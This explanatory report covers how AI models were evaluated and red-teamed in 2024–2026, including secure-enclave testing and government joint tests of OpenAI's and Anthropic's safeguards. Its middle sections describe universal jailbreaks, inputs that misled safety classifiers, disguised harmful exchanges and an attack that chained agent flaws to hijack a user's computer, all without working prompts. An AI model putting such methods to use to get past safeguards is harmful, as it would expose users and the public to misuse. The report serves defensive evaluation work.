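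Members also met with companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026 and discussed open problems in evaluating agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At about the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to good practice. In it, the network advises testers to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which the multilingual results seem to support. The guide leaves red teaming, trials with human users and most agent-specific problems to other documents.

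The guide also deals with a conflict between fairness and elicitation. Testers should always score different models' answers by the same rules, but they need not always use the same prompts. If the aim is to learn the most that each model can do, a prompt that works badly for one model will understate its ability.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

The network built its guide on a draft that CAISI had published in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST intended the voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff at AI developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside testing firms. CAISI asked for comments by 31 March on questions such as which practices were already established and when other kinds of test would work better.

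The draft reflects CAISI's experience of testing models with American developers, so companies had influenced it before the comment period began. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders cannot match a later change in the text to the company that asked for it. The network's guide still cited the January version in July.

Some commenters published their own letters. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and sought to expand it. The draft focuses on capability, and an average capability score can hide differences in reliability. For example, two models might each answer 80% of questions correctly, but one might get the same questions right every time while the other gets different ones right on each run. A company could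 plan around the first model's weaknesses much more easily.

A related NIST publication covers how to calculate the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions ten times each, and the model gets 70% of the 1,000 answers right. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But if the model always gets the same 70 questions right, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new questions, and the standard error is about 4.6 points.

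NIST recommends a type of model that can separate these sources of variation, called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *q*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* represents the ability of the AI system and *q* the easiness of the question. The analysis treats the questions as a sample from a larger set, so it can estimate how much the score depends on which ones the tester happened to choose. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Its estimates still depend on the benchmark's questions resembling the ones that matter.

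CAISI had said it expected to write guidance on other kinds of evaluation. In November 2026 it released a draft on *uplift*, the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), in which "SI" stands for super intelligence, is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### Testing with both the model and the questions secret

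If a benchmark's questions have leaked into training data, its results are unreliable even when the statistics are good. NIST tries to prevent leaks in its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, by keeping the data away from developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, data owners can submit original questions and learn how leading models perform on them, while developers can submit models and see how they compare with others. Both groups have to trust NIST. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

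Without a trusted intermediary, either the developer gives the evaluator its model or the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator cannot check whether the developer complies. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing external testing methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly.

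In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing with confidential data. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and announces no results. The results so far come from OpenMined's projects with other partners.

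#### How the method works

The method relies on a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot see into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, so someone who physically inspected the memory would find only scrambled data.

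The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. If the software is public, the evaluator can build a copy, calculate its fingerprint, and check that the two match before sending any questions.

Trask and his co-authors divide a test into seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and any scoring code.
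2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no view of what is inside.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the partners exchange dummy versions of the model or questions to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material, and can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
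6. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side the partners have agreed should receive them. It then shuts down.

The sixth step deals with the hardest problem, which is that a developer may not want to reveal how its code runs the model, but an evaluator cannot safely send questions to code that might copy them. The agreed list lets the evaluator approve the code without reading all of it, because code that can only do arithmetic cannot leak the questions.

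#### The two pilots

UK AISI and Anthropic tried an early version of secure-enclave evaluation with OpenMined in 2024. They used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The partners spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it.

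In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, in which both sides used real confidential material. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model on reserve prompts from AILuminate about weapons, cyber attacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

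The benefit for Google DeepMind is a score that outsiders have more reason to believe. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, add that the method could be especially useful for cyber security tests and for government bodies, whose questions are often the most sensitive. Trask and colleagues published no scores for Gemini, so the pilot tested the method without adding to what is known about the model's safety.

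The pilot did not fully carry out the sixth step. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confine it to the agreed list, and knowingly accepted these limits. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the enclave's software to check its fingerprint.

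These gaps mattered more because Google had several roles in the test. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here, Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators relied partly on the company they wanted to hide their questions from. A stricter test would use a cloud run by someone else and independent verification. The 2024 pilot used Microsoft's cloud, but that pilot had no real secrets to protect.

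Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many connected machines. An enclave slows computation by less than 5%, but a cluster of enclaves could reveal information through the timing of messages between machines. Researchers had not yet addressed this risk when they described the 2024 pilot.

None of the seven steps in a double-blind test requires the developer to prove that the hidden model is the one it sells, so evaluators would also need another way to match the weights in the enclave to the public product. They would still need the developer's help with elicitation, and if they cannot show the developer their questions, they will find it harder to ask why the model failed them.

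## Joint tests of safeguards against misuse, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI shared confidential details of their safeguards with American and British officials, who told them where the safeguards failed. Repairing safeguards requires more openness than double-blind tests, which suit partners who want to keep secrets from each other. Developers can fix a weakness only if someone describes it to them, and testers find weaknesses faster when they know how the safeguard works.

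The usual argument for these partnerships is that each side knows things the other doesn't. A government weapons expert knows which questions suggest that someone is designing a nuclear bomb, but only the company's engineers can change how its chatbot responds to them, and they have no lawful way to learn the secrets behind the expert's judgement. The argument is strongest for partnerships where nobody else could supply the missing knowledge.

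### The nuclear-safety classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff red-teamed Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in a secure environment for a year. The partners then built a *classifier*, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to separate conversations about developing a nuclear weapon from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. This is difficult because both kinds of conversation involve the same physics.

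Anthropic describes the work in roughly these steps:

1. NNSA staff used their red teaming to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one.
2. They wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to share it with the company.
3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time.
4. Starting from example prompts supplied by the agency, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless.
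5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the scores matched the correct labels.
6. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and the partners repeated the cycle.

The second step made the rest possible because a list of warning signs can reveal much less than the knowledge behind it. Anthropic has not said whether it trained a new model on the list or gave the list to an existing model as instructions.

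Anthropic did not want to show its users' conversations to a national security agency, so the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. The last figure became the headline, as in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), but it depends on the mix of prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

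0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73

Only about 27% of the prompts were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have been right 73% of the time. By the exact method, no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.5%. Anthropic concluded that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 80 prompts are too few to establish that.

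The figures may also overstate the classifier's performance. The partners refined it after seeing its results on artificial prompts, and Anthropic does not mention setting aside unseen prompts for the final score.

#### Why a low false-alarm rate matters

Misuse is rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. In a hypothetical example with rounded numbers, 100 out of a million conversations are attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, and a filter catches 95 of them.

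| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 45,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, which the nuclear test does not rule out, a reviewer would have to read about 475 flagged conversations to find one real attempt. At 0.01%, the reviewer would read about two. Improving detection would help much less than reducing false alarms, since catching all 100 attempts would add only five correct flags. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

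To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the partners would have needed to test about 3,700 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

A second check on the flagged conversations can reduce the burden. If a filter flags 10,000 harmless conversations and a second check clears 99% of them, 100 remain. The second check has to use something the filter did not, or it will tend to repeat the filter's mistakes.

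#### Results on real conversations

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Real conversations were more varied than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic's second check, which summarises several flagged conversations together, provided enough context to identify them as harmless.

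Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running, and offers this as evidence that it catches harmful conversations in use. This is a fairer test than one in which the people who built the filter also wrote the prompts. But the red-teamers were using deliberately worrying prompts, which are probably easier to detect than those of someone posing as a student. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on real traffic, but it has not published counts of correct flags or false alarms, so outsiders cannot fill in the table with real numbers.

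Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the whole exercise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. Her argument is strong for the secrets themselves but weaker for the help a model might give by collecting and explaining public information. A classifier can also draw attention to a user who is trying to build a weapon, whatever the model knows. The year of red teaming should have shown how much useful help Claude could give, but the partners have not published the findings, so outsiders can make a rough estimate of the classifier's accuracy but cannot judge how much it was needed.

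This is still the best example of complementary knowledge in the field. A university laboratory could have built a similar filter, but it could not have checked the labels against classified knowledge of weapons. Every developer could use the same list of indicators, and Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

### Access to the companies' safeguards in 2025

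On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of a longer collaboration with CAISI and UK AISI. The testers had looked for ways around the companies' safeguards, especially *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe similar kinds of access. OpenAI gave the access listed in the table to UK AISI for its work on biological misuse, and Anthropic gave it to both US CAISI and UK AISI.

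| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions | Prototypes of the safeguards | Several early versions of its classifiers |
| Protections removed | "Helpful-only" models; chosen safeguards switched off | Models ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse; details of the safeguards' design | Designs, known flaws and detailed content rules |
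| View of a safeguard at work | The written reasoning of the monitoring models | The classifiers' scores in real time |
| Contact with engineers | Meetings about once a week | Daily at critical times |

Testers who can see a filter's score or reasoning can learn how close a failed attempt came to succeeding and what stopped it, which helps them improve the next attempt. Some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but also make the model's answers worse. Testers can measure how much dangerous ability remains by comparing those answers with the answers of a model without safeguards.

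This access also makes the results harder to apply to real attackers, who don't have it. OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue when an ordinary user might have been banned.

### Flaws in OpenAI's systems

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards it had designed for models that could.

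OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automatic checks. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a slower *monitor*, itself a reasoning model, then judges whether the content is dangerous and can block it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the classifier caught 96% of biology content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous ones, and 65% of the examples it flagged were dangerous. The 65% figure would probably be different in ordinary use, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

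UK AISI started testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, at first on an older model, o3, with an earlier set of protections. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. Over four rounds, the testers found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven before the release. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

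Depending on the report, OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, corrected errors in how the system enforced its policies, or changed the product's settings where content could enter or leave without being checked. It also used UK AISI's jailbreaks to measure whether later versions of the monitor had improved.

Unlike the joint tests of 2024, the work on ChatGPT Agent led to fixes that OpenAI reported publicly. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* called it the first case its author knew of in which a government body had directly made a model safer. That judgment relies on OpenAI's own report, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how many flaws an outsider had found in its safeguards.

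#### CAISI's security test

CAISI meanwhile examined whether an outsider could use ChatGPT Agent to attack its user, a question of product security rather than misuse by customers. After learning about the design through early access, CAISI's team tested the released product and found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

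At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI staff then found a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, and their demonstration succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

This is the clearest case from 2025 of an evaluation changing what a company did, because the company made a specific fix almost immediately after a specific report. It also shows why the first judgement of a flaw can be wrong. The flaws looked harmless at first, and a team that knew only conventional computer security might have stopped there. A team that knew only language models might never have found them.

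### Flaws in Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's main defence against jailbreaks was a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. In an early automated test, Anthropic tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters greatly reduced the success rate, which was 86% without them. However, prompts generated in advance are a limited test, because a person can study a filter and adapt.

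CAISI and UK AISI tested successive versions of the classifiers, including those protecting Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release. They found inputs that made the classifiers misinterpret what they were processing, and several ways to disguise harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them. They also built software that gradually refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had patched the vulnerability to misleading inputs and was still using the automated attack to improve its defences.

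One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards to address the underlying weakness, because blocking that method alone would have left related methods open. The restructuring could have improved safety more than a dozen separate patches, but Anthropic has not said how much safer the new structure was. Its account of the collaboration also did not give the total number of flaws or how long each took to repair, so its repair speed cannot be compared with OpenAI's.

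Such a redesign can require more computing. In a later generation of the classifiers, a filter that examines both sides of a conversation together cut successful jailbreaks by human red-teamers by more than half but used 50% more computing, according to Anthropic. Anthropic then put a filter that uses little computing in front of a more accurate one. The first filter can raise more false alarms because a flagged conversation goes to the second filter instead of ending in a refusal. This later design may or may not descend from the redesign that the government testers prompted.

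### How much the governments contributed

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose and benefit from looking careful. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* add little, since they mainly refer readers to the companies' posts. The institutes publicly endorsed those posts, so the companies are unlikely to have invented the findings. But the institutes also have an interest in the results, because they benefit from looking useful.

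It is harder to estimate what would have happened without the governments, but OpenAI also used private testers, whose results offer a rough comparison. FAR.AI, a private testing organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three partial weaknesses, none of which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI reports that FAR.AI then spent 80 hours on GPT-5 and found one possible way past the monitoring, but it made the model's answers much worse. UK AISI found a jailbreak of GPT-5 that evaded every layer.

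UK AISI did better than FAR.AI, but the comparison is not fair. UK AISI had been studying the safeguards for months, knew more about their design and could read the monitor's reasoning. FAR.AI might have found the same jailbreak under those conditions. Nobody has published a matched test, in which teams of similar skill, only one of them from a government, get the same time and access.

The argument from complementary knowledge is therefore weaker for jailbreaks than for nuclear weapons. Private specialists get round filters for a living, and the knowledge this takes is not a state secret. In one campaign on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI employed 16 experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Developers can also automate much of the search. By July 2026 OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor, to look for universal jailbreaks.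 In 2025 the institutes seem to have added a skilled team that the company trusted with confidential material and that had enough time to use it. Government status probably helped them win that trust, but there may be other ways to win it.

The companies also shaped what the tests measured. Testers tried to get answers to forbidden biological requests that OpenAI supplied, so a harm missing from OpenAI's list could have gone untested. UK AISI cautions that compliance with a forbidden request may not show the real risk, because the answer could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

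#### Flaws that nobody found

A list of repaired flaws proves that the testers were useful, but not that they found most of the flaws. One way to estimate how many remain unfound, adapted from a method biologists use to count fish, is to have two teams search separately and count the flaws that both find. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 2 are on both lists. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws (2 of 10), so its 8 flaws are perhaps a fifth of the total, which suggests 40 altogether. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so 24 would remain unfound.

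The estimate is usually too low when some flaws are easier to find than others, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. It would still be more informative than a count of repairs. Neither company has published how many flaws its government and private testers both found.

### Later tests of the repairs

When OpenAI patched the seven jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent, it promised to return the updated system to the testers. The next results came with GPT-5, which used the same classifier and monitor. UK AISI found several ways around the model's trained refusals, but the monitor flagged the resulting answers. A single jailbreak evaded every layer and was still "being patched" when OpenAI published its report, so the earlier patches had not made the system secure. OpenAI did not say whether any of the original seven jailbreaks still worked, and the GPT-5 results do not establish whether those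 patches held.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the whole system was substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would normally have led to a ban. OpenAI offered some evidence that such warnings lead to bans: it ran two days of traffic from its own red-teamers through its enforcement process, and its staff identified and banned every active tester. But paid testers may try less hard to hide than criminals would, so a covert test of the kind the US government ran in 2026 is a better check on whether a company notices an attack.

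UK AISI published its own figures that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse to the older system. For the newer one, the expert had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes progress of this kind to extra layers of protection and to greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks, and joint testing was only part of those efforts.

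UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to find such a jailbreak. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The improvement was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and even well-defended ones were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer put into them.

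Before the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response, but the version it then gave the institute had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that UK AISI therefore could not verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also says the launch version blocked all the verified serious jailbreaks from a separate set of external tests.

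## Wider agreements, classified benchmarks and withheld results in 2026

CAISI began 2026 with the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024. By August it had agreements with five leading developers, and the White House had set up a separate process, centred on the National Security Agency (NSA), for testing what their models can do in a cyber attack. Meanwhile, CAISI had stopped publishing its findings about models, so outsiders could check less of the government's testing even as it expanded.

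Much of this followed Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Mythos had strong hacking abilities and that Anthropic gave it first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before a wider release.

### The agreements of May 2026

In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Like the 2024 agreements, they provide for joint research and for testing models before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the priorities of the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not announce which terms had changed.

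The announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering some form of clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Companies also signed agreements in 2024 while politicians were discussing a stricter measure, a California bill. The timing suggests that the prospect of stricter rules may have encouraged companies to sign, but negotiations with three large companies probably started well before the reports appeared.

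By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. It did not break the total down by company, subject, or whether the tests came before or after release. With that many evaluations, testing had become routine, but the total does not measure how thorough it was. CAISI also credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, so the best public examples are still the fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2025.

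The agreements let evaluators from across the government take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. They also allow tests in classified environments, where specialists can write tasks based on secret knowledge because the questions don't have to pass through a company's ordinary servers. In the o1 test of 2024, by contrast, NSA specialists only reviewed existing tasks and records.

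Secrecy may weaken elicitation. If a model fails a classified task because a tool is badly configured, a company engineer without a security clearance can't check the record and point out the fault. Developers often remove a model's safeguards for CAISI, which addresses refusals but not undetected tool faults.

Microsoft announced its American and British agreements together. With CAISI and NIST, it is developing more systematic adversarial tests for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, building on its own red team's tools for detecting tampered models. With UK AISI, it is studying how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. That last subject is largely separate from national security, and a company with many ordinary users may have more to offer on it than a weapons specialist would.

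### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with the following steps:

1. *Build the benchmark.* The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. They consult several other offices, including NIST.
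2. *Set the threshold.* The agencies determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
3. *Request an assessment.* A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. *Provide access.* The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property.
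5. *Choose trusted partners.* The developer and the government together select organisations that will get the model early, to help them secure critical infrastructure.

Steps three to five are voluntary. The section ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", not from its public release, as press reports often describe it. If those partners had the model for two weeks before the public did, a government that used its full 30 days would first see it about six weeks before public release. Giving the American government access before everyone else later caused trouble for the British.

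The order allows at most 30 days and sets no minimum. Thirty days is enough for automated and hand-tuned tests of the kind UK AISI runs, but trials with human participants could take the full 30 days. The online commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* says an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and calls the cut sensible because 90 days is longer than a product cycle.

The NSA director's role is somewhat unclear because "such a determination" could mean choosing a threshold, deciding that a particular model has crossed it, or both. Most commentators assume the phrase means both.

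The process also covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, so CAISI's agreements remain the main American route for testing other dangers before release. The NSA is a natural choice for a cyber benchmark, since few organizations know as much about real attacks. But the third section includes CAISI, which had by then run more than 40 evaluations, only through its parent, NIST, which is one of several offices to consult.

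The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss dangerous models: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also points out that the order relies on existing budgets, and that a government that gathers sensitive details of many companies' models creates a target for spies and criminals.

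### Voluntary review after the June export controls

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to create a licence for AI models, because the order invokes no statute that would permit one. Ten days after the signing, however, the Commerce Department used its existing power to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took both models off the market. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

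This decision was not based on a joint evaluation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak and was not based on formal tests or an agreed threshold. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls took effect. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI went ahead with it the next day.

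The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a persistent critic of the president, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects that the government acted without published standards or recourse to the courts. The charge of licensing fits the releases of June and July better than it fits the order, which does not require developers to get approval. But a developer that had watched a rival lose its newest products for 19 days had a strong reason to wait for approval anyway.

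Pressure of this kind gives developers more to lose from an evaluation. Under the 2024 agreements, an alarming result led at worst to awkward questions. Once such a result could lead to a ban, a company would be less likely to refuse access but would also have less reason to help testers get the most out of its model. Officials can easily verify that a company has handed over a model, but not that its engineers have given their best advice on eliciting its capabilities.

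### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government had no need to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft.

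The next day, officials took companies through the document. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, reports Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people whom officials had briefed at these meetings. They gave the following details to Axios for *Scoop* (2026):

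- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- The framework excludes open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
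- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office runs the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

The request for nearly finished models addresses a weakness of the o1 test, which used an unfinished version, but it also leaves less time to fix serious problems. The limits on employees could make elicitation harder if they apply to the developer's own engineers, who are most likely to notice when a test uses the model incorrectly.

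Excluding open models is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that the distinction will become harder to justify if open models catch up with closed ones in cyber skills. But the government would gain little from asking for the strongest foreign open models. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. CAISI can test such models without anyone's consent once they are public, as it did with DeepSeek, but it loses the month of warning before release.

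Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source laboratories also have a commercial objection, because they fear customers will come to prefer closed models with an implied government seal of approval. Regulators in medicine and aviation published disclaimers and findings to limit this kind of advantage, but AI firms outside the August meetings cannot read the rules.

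On 12 August, after the deadline, Campus Technology reported that the White House had not yet decided what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. There is no public list of the models that the NSA has designated, or of those it has assessed and cleared, so outsiders cannot tell how often developers use the process or whether it has led anyone to change a model.

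### The case for secrecy and the case for outside checks

Keeping a cyber benchmark secret stops developers from training on the questions, as in any held-out test. A published benchmark would also show attackers which methods the government knows about and, by omission, which it does not. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, is otherwise hostile to the scheme but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

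Semafor's *View* offers a less obvious reason for withholding results. Its columnist thinks the companies know more about AI safety than the government does, and that the reviews really serve to give officials early knowledge of new abilities useful for attack and defence. On that view, the reviews are partly intelligence work, which a government would naturally keep private. That would also make them a weaker substitute for safety testing, because an agency that finds a useful new way of attacking computers may want to keep it secret.

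These arguments support some kinds of secrecy much better than others.

| What is secret | Benefit of secrecy | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Prevents training on the test and hides gaps in defences | Outsiders cannot judge whether the tasks measure real danger |
| Threshold | Makes it harder to aim just below the line | Developers cannot predict whether a model is covered |
| Rules of the review | Small | Excluded firms and allied governments cannot plan |
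| Criteria for trusted partners | Small | The government or a developer can favour its friends |
| Detailed findings | Keeps methods of attack from criminals | Nobody outside can find mistakes |
| Number, length and outcome of reviews | Small | Congress and the public cannot tell whether the process works |

A government can publish its thresholds while keeping its methods of assessment classified. De Mooy points out that American export controls on encryption and computing hardware did this for decades. The published thresholds included the length of an encryption key, so a company could look up whether the rules applied to its product.

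AI has no measure of danger as simple as key length. The nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training. Earlier American and Californian proposals set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. A developer knows how much computation it will use before training starts, but the amount is a poor guide to hacking ability. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, and training at the end of development can add dangerous skills while using too little computation to push a model over the threshold. De Mooy therefore suggests using a public screen, based on computation or on broad types of capability, to determine who has to talk to the government, and secret tests to determine the result.

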